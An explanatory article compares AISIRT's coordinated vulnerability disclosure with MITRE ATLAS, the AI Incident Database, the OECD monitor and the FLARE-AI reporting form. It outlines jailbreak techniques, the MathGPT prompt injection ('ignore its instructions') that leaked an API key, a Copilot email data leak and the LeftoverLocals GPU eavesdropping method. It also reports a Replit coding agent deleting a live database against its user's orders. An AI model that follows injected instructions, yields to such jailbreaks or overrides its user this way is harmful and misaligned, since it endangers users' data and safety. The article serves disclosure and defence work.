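# AISIRT Compared with Other Efforts to Report AI Incidents and Flaws

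## What is AISIRT, and what happens to a flaw reported to it?

The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) is a group at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It receives reports of security weaknesses in AI systems and works with the companies behind those systems to fix the weaknesses, ideally before attackers learn of them. Some other organizations index news stories about people harmed by AI, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use, while AISIRT focuses more on getting reported flaws fixed.

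### Flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and hazards

People who work on AI safety use a few words differently from people who work on computer security, so an example helps define them. Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot that can look up customers' bookings.

A **flaw** is any condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred. For example, the chatbot has a flaw if it sometimes invents refund terms, against the company's rule that it quote only the published ones. A **vulnerability** is a flaw that an attacker could exploit to breach security, such as one that lets a customer get other travelers' passport numbers by pasting certain text into the chatbot. An **incident** is an event in which the system has contributed to actual harm, loss or a policy violation. Examples are a customer getting the passport numbers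 this way, or a traveler losing money by canceling a trip because of an invented refund. A **hazard** is a condition that could lead to an incident but has not yet done so, such as the passport vulnerability before anyone exploits it.

AISIRT takes its idea of a vulnerability from older work on software. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) lists design decisions, configuration and unexpected interactions between systems as possible causes, along with programming errors. This covers a good deal of AI misbehavior, but only if the policy violated is a security policy, a condition that causes problems later.

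### Who set it up, and why

The institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the world's first computer security incident response team, has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988, long before the institute turned to AI. It practices coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which it tells the affected vendors about a vulnerability privately, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes it. Householder and colleagues explain that publication comes last because a public warning without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until a remedy is available.

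In the summer of 2023, researchers at the institute decided that AI needed its own team. The team was partly operational by August and fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The article covers a 2024 conference talk by Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, and Gregory Touhill, who directed the institute's CERT division. They said their data showed a steady rise in attacks on AI systems and in attacks that used AI. The Software Engineering Institute announced the team on 28 November 2023. In *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, Carnegie Mellon University also promised to support the security response work that President Biden's executive order on AI had called for that autumn.

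The sponsors are in the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. McIlvenny and Touhill said the team focuses on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use, but Touhill told the network that it accepts reports from government, industry and consumers.

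AISIRT is probably best understood as AI expertise added to CERT/CC, since it shares CERT/CC's reporting form and case platform. McIlvenny and Touhill listed four components: an incident response element, tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that tracks developments in the field. Outsiders can follow only the vulnerability work from start to finish.

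### The path of a report

People can report a flaw through the form that CERT/CC uses for ordinary software or through FLARE-AI, a shared reporting site for AI flaws that connects to CERT/CC's systems. Analysts from CERT/CC and AISIRT then review the report and decide whether to take it further, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (July 2026). An AI system may mix several programming languages and run across clouds that belong to different companies, which Touhill said makes it extremely difficult to tell an attack from a defect. Touhill added that developers had caused some of the reported problems themselves by skipping normal engineering practice in a race to market.

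Then the coordinators look for everyone affected. A reporter tends to know about one product and, as McIlvenny points out, is not checking whether other vendors, or the firms that build on their models, share the same weakness. Householder and colleagues list cases with many vendors among the main reasons for bringing in a coordinator, along with disputes between the parties and reporters who lack the time or experience to manage a disclosure themselves.

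Reporters, vendors and coordinators handle the private part of a case together in VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, an online platform. Vendors test their products there, state whether they are affected, and often ask for more time.

If the vulnerability qualifies, it gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, the standard public number for a known software vulnerability. The nonprofit MITRE runs the numbering program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is its sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Spring and colleagues explain that the numbers go to vulnerabilities in a product's implementation or in a protocol, not to configuration errors or whole categories of weakness.

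Finally, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note that describes the problem, its impact and any remedy. The note also lists each vendor's status, with any statement from the vendor.

### LeftoverLocals, September 2023 to January 2024

One case illustrates all of this. GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, run short programs called kernels one after another. Each kernel can use a small, fast store called local memory. Tyler Sorensen of the security firm Trail of Bits found that some GPUs did not clear this memory between kernels, so a kernel could read data left by the previous one, even if the two belonged to different users of the same machine.

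Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes an attack that uses the leak to eavesdrop on somebody else's conversation with a language model. The attacker's program first collects enough of the model's weights to recognize which openly available model is running. It then waits for the model's last layer, whose input is small enough to fit entirely in local memory. The program copies that input, combines it with the public weights, and recomputes the model's answer. On one AMD card, the leak came to about 5.5 megabytes per kernel run and 181 megabytes per query. The listening code can be under ten lines long, but it must run on the victim's machine.

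Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later, CERT/CC acknowledged it, began contacting vendors and set a provisional publication date of 11 December. AMD replied on 14 September and Qualcomm the next day. On 22 September, CERT/CC shared the case with the Khronos Group, which maintains GPU programming standards. Khronos provided contacts at more of the affected companies. Vendors asked for more time, so in November Trail of Bits moved the date to 16 January 2024. Apple replied on 13 January, after repeated attempts to contact it through CERT/CC. The next day, Google reported that some chips from Imagination Technologies were also affected, which Trail of Bits had not seen in its own tests. The flaw was published as CVE-2023-4969 on 16 January, 130 days after the first report.

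| Company | Position around publication |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in its A17 and M3 chips; an M2 MacBook Air still appeared to leak |
| AMD | Affected, and still working on mitigations |
| Qualcomm | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA, Arm | Not affected |
| Intel | No reply to Trail of Bits, whose tests found no leak |
| Microsoft | Considered the behavior "by design" and closed its case |

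AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* rates the problem as medium severity and offers a new operating mode that keeps processes from running in parallel and clears the chip's registers between them.

Coordination seems to have helped here, but only partly. Some fixes shipped before the leak became public, and a company that Trail of Bits had thought safe turned out to be exposed. But AMD's chips and some of Apple's laptops were still vulnerable on the day the details came out. It is also hard to say how much of the credit belongs to AISIRT, which was only partly running when the report arrived. Trail of Bits thanks Vijay Sarvepalli and Ben Koo of CERT/CC, and CERT/CC's published note lists them as its authors, but neither mentions AISIRT.

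### Where software practice fits AI badly

LeftoverLocals was an AI case mainly because people run AI models on GPUs; the flaw was not in a model. The vendors could name the affected chips, ship new firmware, and check that the memory was now empty. A weakness in a language model is much harder to locate, fix, and check in this way.

Models behave probabilistically, so the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper behind the reporting site, says that models lack "distinct exploited and non-exploited states". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2022 that a system that adapts to its users can have a vulnerability that exists for only one user. Touhill went further and said that with a model that keeps learning, investigators can never quite recreate the moment when the problem occurred. That is about right for a commercial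 service that its owner updates without notice, but it is an overstatement for a fixed model whose weights and settings have been saved.

Flaws in AI systems can also be difficult to fix. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI* warns that a fix may require retraining, that retraining can make the model worse at its normal tasks, and that sometimes no fix is feasible. The owner must then either accept the vulnerability or switch the system off.

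In April 2025 CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a vulnerability note about two jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. One asked the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it. The other asked how the model should *not* answer a request, then alternated between normal and forbidden questions. Nearly identical wording worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and several other services, and CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness.

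The note names services but not their versions, presumably because the public cannot see any. Under "Solution", it reports that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but six of the seven vendors it lists had sent no statement. Outsiders have no good way to find out which services changed or when.

The seventh vendor, DeepSeek, called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC published the reply and marked DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, even though the body of the same note lists DeepSeek among the services affected by that jailbreak.

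Who is right depends on whether a rule against, for example, explaining how to make a weapon counts as a *security* policy. If it does, a reliable jailbreak is a vulnerability under CERT/CC's own definition. If it is a content rule, the jailbreak is still a flaw, but CERT/CC's procedures were not built for it. The argument for the broad reading is that outcomes matter more than mechanisms, since leaked data does the same harm whether the attacker exploited a database or wrote a clever prompt. This argument is weaker for forbidden text, which often violates the company's own usage policy rather than harming a person. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks as low severity on their own.

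In August 2024, CERT/CC staff described their experience with such cases in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, which *FLARE-AI* cites as work that extends coordinated disclosure to AI. McIlvenny and Touhill had presented their own lessons that spring. The first was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, so the mature processes of cybersecurity should be kept and adapted. They also said that vulnerabilities occur throughout an AI system, that complexity makes diagnosis harder, and that tools for finding the vulnerabilities "aren't there yet". McIlvenny guessed that at least a fifth of AISIRT's structure would have to change.

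The remark about tools has become outdated fastest, at least for ordinary software. In July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on vulnerabilities that AI discovers, and more than 700 people registered. Speakers described too many findings, including duplicates, false positives, and real bugs that arrived faster than anyone could check or fix them. CERT/CC's scope has also widened, as the jailbreak note shows. In April 2026, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE program.

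The balance of power between reporters and developers has changed less. *Mind the Gap* (2024) called for an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. Two years later, Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the labs listen but dispute severity, decide for themselves when to fix flaws, and promise nothing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of those labs, so they presumably treat unknown researchers worse.

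### Two vulnerabilities, or six thousand?

Published counts of AI vulnerabilities differ by a factor of thousands. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) found that, as of September 2022, only one CVE entry concerned a flaw in a machine-learning model. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) put the number at two. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues), a study from the security company Trend Micro, counted 6,086 AI-related CVEs between 2018 and 2025, including 2,130 in 2025.

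Both kinds of count can be correct because they measure different things. The small ones cover flaws in what a model has learned. Girnus and colleagues searched about 330,000 CVE records by keyword, had a language model check the matches, and kept those that directly affected AI systems. Just over half of the resulting entries (3,127) concern GPUs and other hardware, including drivers. Another 1,624 concern the software frameworks that developers use to build models. Even the category called "AI model security" covers the servers and engines that run models. Among entries with a recorded type of weakness, the most common type was cross-site scripting, a web bug unrelated to what a model has learned. LeftoverLocals would qualify for a count like this but not for the small ones.

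The counts are low partly because of the CVE rules. A general way of fooling image classifiers looks more like a category of weakness than a defect in one product, and categories don't get CVE identifiers. Spring and colleagues focused their 2021 study on what would change if machine-learning flaws did get identifiers, and asked whether an identifier should apply to the algorithm or to one trained model. Such a flaw can go through the whole process without getting one. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* recounts that when researchers found a way past Cylance's machine-learning antivirus software, CERT/CC published a note but the flaw received no CVE identifier.

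The large counts are also somewhat suspect because they often come from companies that sell security products. Fluency Security, a rival vendor, has complained that one tally of more than 400 AI vulnerabilities in 2024 included almost any problem with a programming interface. The totals also don't measure how dangerous the flaws are. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the CVE forum that the CVE program exists to solve a naming problem, and that a longer list partly reflects more people reporting.

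### What AISIRT has handled

There is no good public figure for AISIRT's output. Second-hand sources give a total of more than 100 vulnerabilities reported by the community. Even if that total is accurate, it counts submissions, which may considerably outnumber the vulnerabilities the team confirmed or got fixed. Carnegie Mellon's July 2026 account describes the team's procedure in some detail but does not give the number of reports received or rejected, the share that ended in a CVE identifier or a public note, or the typical time to a fix.

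Secrecy explains part of this. Touhill said around the time of the launch that every AI report the team had received was then under embargo. But an annual total would not expose any vendor, and other teams give one. Cerkovnik said in August 2026 that CISA's vulnerability response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Counting CERT/CC's published notes would not give a total for AISIRT either, because the LeftoverLocals and jailbreak notes do not identify AISIRT's part, if any.

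## How do MITRE ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor differ from AISIRT?

MITRE ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are public collections. Unlike AISIRT, they don't aim to get particular products fixed. ATLAS describes how attackers work, and the other two record harm, mostly harm reported in the news. Human editors run the AI Incident Database, while language models do most of the sorting for the OECD monitor.

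### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, three years before AISIRT. MITRE and Microsoft released the matrix with 11 other organizations, including the Software Engineering Institute. Microsoft (2020) described the institute's part as input from researchers, and the credits in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* list one of them, Nathan VanHoudnos. He later co-wrote the 2024 paper by the institute's CERT/CC on the lessons of AI disclosure.

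MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalog of the methods attackers use against ordinary computer systems. The basic entry is a technique, one way for an attacker to reach an intermediate goal, called a tactic. For the tactic "reconnaissance", one technique is to read a company's technical blogs to work out how it uses AI. Each technique also has a maturity label, which is "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", from lowest to highest. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a feasible technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. In the July 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026), reading technical blogs is only feasible, acquiring public datasets is demonstrated, and the broader technique of acquiring public AI components is realized.

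ATLAS case studies show how attackers combine techniques. One concerns MathGPT, an application that used the language model GPT-3 to write Python code for solving users' math problems. An outsider suspected that the application ran whatever code the model wrote, and tested this by telling it to ignore its instructions and print "Hello World", which it did. The outsider then asked for code that would display the system's settings, which included the secret key that the application used to pay for GPT-3. Another prompt made the application hang by running an endless computation. ATLAS breaks the case into nine steps and links each to a technique, so a company with a similar product can see where it might stop a similar attack.

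Some ATLAS case studies cover real attacks, such as Twitter users teaching the chatbot Tay to repeat racist language. Others cover tests by researchers, including one that got malicious files past Kaspersky's antivirus model. The number of case studies is therefore not a count of incidents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Agent Incident Registry*, where they list ATLAS among the resources that organize techniques rather than disclosed events.

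Outsiders can propose techniques and case studies for ATLAS, and MITRE's team now publishes updates monthly. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks, supported the latest round of work. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that this round added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. By November it had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and it has grown since. ATLAS is intended for security analysts and AI developers, who can use it to assess threats or plan exercises in which they attack their own systems.

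### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

Companies may not want to publicize attacks on their own systems, so in October 2024 MITRE opened a more private channel called AI Incident Sharing. Anyone can report an incident through a public website, and MITRE (2024) then considers the submitter's organization for membership in a "trusted community". Members receive anonymized data about incidents at other organizations. The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks, and MITRE compares it to a program it runs for sharing aviation safety data.

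The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the MITRE research group that developed the scheme, based its records on STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. It wanted records to cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. Such records could help other organizations protect themselves. The launch announcement describes companies warning one another, but it does not include getting the vendor to repair the system, which is AISIRT's central task.

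It is unclear how active AI Incident Sharing is now. In May 2025, Sundar (2025) said that the next phase of the center's work would identify and share emerging AI security incidents, and the submission form was online that July. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reviewed what that phase had achieved. They described a new process for analyzing major AI security events quickly, and its first report, but did not mention AI Incident Sharing. The scheme may still be running, but its data go only to members, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much those members exchange.

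### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database comes from a different tradition, that of studying accidents to avoid repeating them. Sean McGregor made the case for it in a 2021 paper, and his nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it.

An entry is "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Near misses and unproven accusations can therefore qualify, and the event need not involve an attacker or a security failure.

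The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions in the first half of 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each, and the rest were anonymous. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Contributors mostly submit stories they happen to read, although some run keyword searches or use machine translation to find cases in other languages.

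Human editors then review each submission and group reports of the same event. One copy of the database held 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports, or nearly five per incident. Editors sometimes combine several closely related events into one entry, especially when the press covered them as a single story.

Researchers are among the main users of the AI Incident Database. CSET supplied an optional classification that distinguishes actual harm from harm that might have happened. A project at MIT also classifies the incidents by cause and type of risk.

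### The OECD's monitor and its reporting framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, surveyed existing definitions of AI incidents in 2023 and published its own in 2024. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. It lists events that could plausibly lead to an incident as hazards.

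The OECD monitor doesn't need anyone to submit reports. It takes groups of articles about the same event from a commercial news service, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. This makes it much faster than volunteers and editors, but the software makes mistakes that an editor would probably catch. It compares articles within a moving four-day window, so it can count a lawsuit filed a month after an accident as a second incident. It also picks up what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are stories about a general pattern rather than one event.

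The OECD monitor mainly serves policymakers, researchers and others who want to follow trends. They can filter entries on the website by country, type of harm and type of system, but they cannot download the whole collection, only 100 results at a time.

In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, separate from its monitor. It lists the questions an incident report should answer, so that countries can collect comparable information. *FLARE-AI* notes that some countries, such as the Netherlands, use the framework to share information internally, but that the public cannot submit reports through it.

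### Why the counts cannot be compared

In the first half of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The same paper gives good reason to doubt that the OECD really finds six times as many incidents.

The researchers searched both collections for US cases from 2024 and 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 85 matches, but only four individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives. The AI Incident Database returned only 14 matches, but eight were individual cases. Of the other six, three were reports of safety tests and three were composite narratives.

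The smaller database therefore seems to have held more distinct cases on this topic. The comparison covered only one topic, and the OECD search used the website's filters, which may have hidden some cases. The comparison is also not wholly independent, because McGregor is also an author of the paper. Still, a drop from 85 to four is large enough that the OECD's total should not be read as a count of separate events.

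Both collections are also biased toward what journalists cover. Before an incident gets into either one, somebody has to notice the harm, realize that an AI system was involved, keep a record and tell someone. Then the database has to find the report. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user is much more likely to get through all these stages than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain neighborhoods in a country where few people speak English, even if the model harms far more people.

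The gap between recorded and actual incidents can be enormous. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures to estimate how often US users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm and got a harmful or inadequate response. They estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, when the two databases together had about a hundred matching entries. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. It also suggests that the share of all conversations seeking such support that went badly fell from about 60% to a third, since the number of people seeking it from chatbots had tripled. The number of incidents can therefore rise even as systems become safer per use.

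News coverage is an especially poor guide to AISIRT's kind of work, because when a vendor repairs a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, there is no victim and often little for reporters to write about. Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence of how little vulnerability records and harm records overlap. They drew on 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, to compile a registry of 487 events involving AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools. Researchers had responsibly disclosed 199 of these events as vulnerabilities or similar threats, and only two of the 199 had caused real harm. Another 92 were failures without any attacker, and 87 of those had caused harm. The registry is not a representative sample, but a vulnerability coordinator and a harm database could clearly both do their jobs well and have few cases in common.

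Two of the registry's events from the summer of 2025 show the difference. In June, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, although nobody documented harm to a customer. This case fits AISIRT or ATLAS well, but the OECD would count it as a hazard at most. In July, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Both news-based collections would clearly count this as an incident, but it fits ATLAS poorly because there was no attacker, and AISIRT would have to decide whether it involved a security flaw.

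### What each form asks for

*FLARE-AI* also compared the reporting forms. AISIRT uses CERT/CC's form. In the comparison, the ATLAS column describes the form for AI Incident Sharing, not the public catalog, and the OECD column describes the reporting framework, not the monitor or an open public form.

| | CERT/CC | MITRE ATLAS | AI Incident Database | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Vulnerabilities | All incidents | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents |
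| Required fields | 13 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Total fields | 23–29 | 53 | 19 | 29 |
| Allows anonymous reporters | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Process for sharing reports with other parties | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Route to public disclosure | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

MITRE's form is by far the longest, which may discourage people from using it. It also requires reporters to identify themselves, even though members receive only anonymized data. The AI Incident Database requires the least information, presumably because a news article already contains much of what its editors need.

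In the survey of 12 reporting systems, only CERT/CC and Google ask reporters whether they have published the flaw or plan to. A coordinator needs this information to decide which cases are most urgent, but it is less useful to an archive of past events.

The same project documents contact between AISIRT's staff and the two news-based collections. AISIRT's McIlvenny co-wrote *FLARE-AI* with McGregor and others. In the summer of 2025, the team consulted 49 experts, including two from CERT/CC, two from the OECD, and one each from MITRE and the AI Incident Database. They worked on a shared form, not on changing how the other bodies collect their own data.

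### One fraud, seen four ways

Attackers got past a facial recognition system at the Shanghai Tax Authority, used their access to send invoices, and stole $77 million, according to MITRE Engenuity (2024). MITRE (2023) reported that someone had submitted the attack to ATLAS as a case study.

ATLAS focuses on the method. Its case studies include a similar fraud in California. A man made fake driver's licenses from stolen identities and photos of himself in wigs, and uploaded them with selfies to the identity service ID.me to claim unemployment benefits. A bank that checks customers' faces could use such cases to test its own system. If a victim reported the fraud through AI Incident Sharing instead, members would get a version with the names removed.

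The AI Incident Database could add the Shanghai fraud only if there were a public report of it. Its editors could then record who allegedly built the system, who used it and who was harmed, and add later articles to the same entry. The OECD monitor would list the fraud as an incident if its language models detected it in the news. It might well list coverage of a trial months later as a separate incident.

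To open a useful case, AISIRT would need more than a report of the stolen money. Somebody would have to report the weakness itself, including which product the attackers had fooled and how. AISIRT could then contact the manufacturer and look for other products with the same problem. It is the only one of the four with a direct route to a fix, though that route could fail. The weakness might lie in how the tax authority had set up its checks, in which case it would not qualify for a CVE identifier. Even Apple took four months to reply about LeftoverLocals, and a foreign manufacturer might ignore a team in Pittsburgh.

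The public records could also lead to a fix, but less directly. A manufacturer might recognize its own product in the ATLAS case study, and news coverage could embarrass the tax authority into replacing the system. But a news story about a $77 million theft would probably lack the technical detail an engineer would need to reproduce the attack or check that a repair had worked.

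## How would shared reporting of AI flaws by outside researchers work?

AISIRT can start work on a fix only after somebody reports a flaw, and many people who find flaws in AI models never contact it. They may not know that CERT/CC takes such reports, or they may tell only the company whose product they were testing. But the same flaw often affects several companies' models, as the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note did.

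A researcher who wants to warn all of those companies usually has to contact them one at a time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* says that some researchers instead email the developer privately and the report disappears, while others post the flaw on social media, where attackers can read it too.

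### From vulnerabilities to flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure to problems such as bias, which often fall outside the usual definition of a vulnerability. One difficulty is that somebody has to decide when a model's mistakes amount to a flaw, since everyone expects models to make some. If a spam filter misses one email, a report about it is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may require only an update to the training data. A report that explains an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more valuable.

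Cattell and colleagues propose comparing a model's behavior with its stated purpose. Developers would publish an extended model card, a document stating the model's purpose and limits, and unexpected behavior outside those bounds would count as a flaw. A developer could avoid many reports by writing a vague card. The proposal partly addresses this by expanding the scope to include common uses that the developer did not foresee. An independent panel would settle disputes. Without one, a developer could reject a valid report by claiming that the errors were within normal limits, which outsiders often cannot check.

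Organizers tried the procedure at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference. Hundreds of participants tested whether a model matched its model card and submitted statistical evidence. A panel ruled on disagreements.

The next proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), dealt more with who should receive a report. Its 34 authors included AISIRT's McIlvenny. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarize the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would fill in a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the report would also include how often they appear.

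Developers would run disclosure programs that cover safety as well as security. They would also offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the program's rules. Without this promise, a cautious researcher might not test the model, because terms of service may ban reverse engineering or automated data collection.

The 2025 paper also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected, including developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would set a publication date and handle requests for more time. CERT/CC already does this for software vulnerabilities. The center would also do it for flaws such as bad mental health advice, which CERT/CC's procedures do not really cover.

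### What FLARE-AI's designers found

FLARE-AI is an attempt by some of the same people to build the standard report and the routing. They based it on their survey of 12 reporting systems and their consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations. The experts included 14 academics and nine people from AI developers, and most of the organizations were in North America or Europe.

*FLARE-AI* describes five problems. The first is that many researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and AI researchers knew even less about CERT/CC. People who find a channel may still struggle to tell what it accepts. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability program accepts only three. Organizations also sort harms into different categories, which makes their records hard to combine.

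The forms also don't collect the details engineers need. Developers told the designers that they had to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. However, researchers may give up on a longer form.

Organizations that receive a report often don't share it. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports, but the designers found little evidence that AI companies share them with competitors. They also found no common format that would let one organization's software read another's reports.

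The last problem is that a researcher could break the law by documenting that a model produces child sexual abuse material, because even possessing evidence of it can be a crime. Few of the forms give guidance about this.

### The form

FLARE-AI's form starts with three yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two ask whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The answers to these two sort reports into four types.

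| | Someone could misuse the flaw | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

People will not always answer these questions the same way. The sample report in *FLARE-AI* describes a test that copied part of two OpenAI models, and it classifies the test as harm that had already happened. Another researcher might well have called it a vulnerability.

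The form has six required fields, which cover the reporter, the system, the time, and the flaw's type, description and effects. Reporters do not have to give contact details. Depending on earlier answers, the form can offer up to 30 fields, including optional ones for the steps to reproduce the flaw, how often it occurs and any plan to publish.

The designers watched security researchers use early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, then revised it based on these sessions and other consultations. They added an "unknown" option for people who cannot identify the model. They changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the first label sounded as if the reporter was admitting to breaking the rules. They also separated harm to individuals from harm to society. For instance, a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each person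 but a lot across millions of them.

The sessions probably improved the form, but they could not show whether it gets more flaws reported or fixed. *FLARE-AI* leaves the form's effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research.

The finished report is a file in JSON-LD, a format that attaches standard labels to each piece of information. A recipient's software can use the labels to find the affected model and link it to its developer. FLARE-AI can also convert the report to the formats that CERT/CC and some databases use. The reporter can download the file or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators.

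### A jailbreak that works on three chatbots

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets three companies' chatbots to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Nobody has used the instructions yet, but somebody could, so the form classifies the jailbreak as a vulnerability. The researcher selects the three chatbots, and the form displays links to the company policies that the chatbots' answers may violate. The researcher then describes the prompt and how to repeat the attack.

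The researcher must also decide how much of the chatbots' answers to include. The designers describe a block for child abuse material but nothing similar for weapons instructions. Some outside evaluators have their own rules for this. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, the nonprofit Transluce can withhold details that would help someone make such a weapon.

In the last step, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, in this case probably the three developers and CERT/CC, and the researcher can change the selection. Once the report reaches VINCE, CERT/CC and AISIRT can handle it like any other case. McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University that her colleagues could issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for flaws that arrive this way. For this jailbreak, a note seems more likely than an identifier, because a prompt that works on many models looks like a general weakness.

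Only part of this worked when the site opened on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. For other organizations, FLARE-AI produced a file and a list of suggested recipients, and the researcher had to send the report. Carnegie Mellon described VINCE as one of the connected routes, although McIlvenny spoke of the benefits in the future tense. In August, Gleave still called the project early-stage.

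On 17 September, CISA launched VINCE-NT, its own successor to VINCE. French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that it will replace the original. But people can still use the old portal to reach the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), according to a notice on its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to handle a report has had to use VINCE-NT. The notice does not mention FLARE-AI, so it is unclear whether that site's designers have connected it to the new platform.

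### AISIRT's part

McIlvenny spoke at the 2024 workshop where the project began, and co-wrote both the 2025 paper and *FLARE-AI*. Greg Strom, a software engineer at the Software Engineering Institute, did the back-end work on the VINCE connection and is also a co-author. It is unclear from Carnegie Mellon's account whether Strom belongs to AISIRT.

The same account calls McIlvenny and Strom advisers. The author list is consistent with this: the four lead authors come from MIT, Northeastern University, Harvard and the AI company Hugging Face, and neither adviser is among the six people listed as top contributors. In their launch post, Zhu and colleagues name CERT among the organizations they consulted and among those that could receive reports, but they do not mention AISIRT. AISIRT's leader therefore helped shape FLARE-AI, but AISIRT did not lead it.

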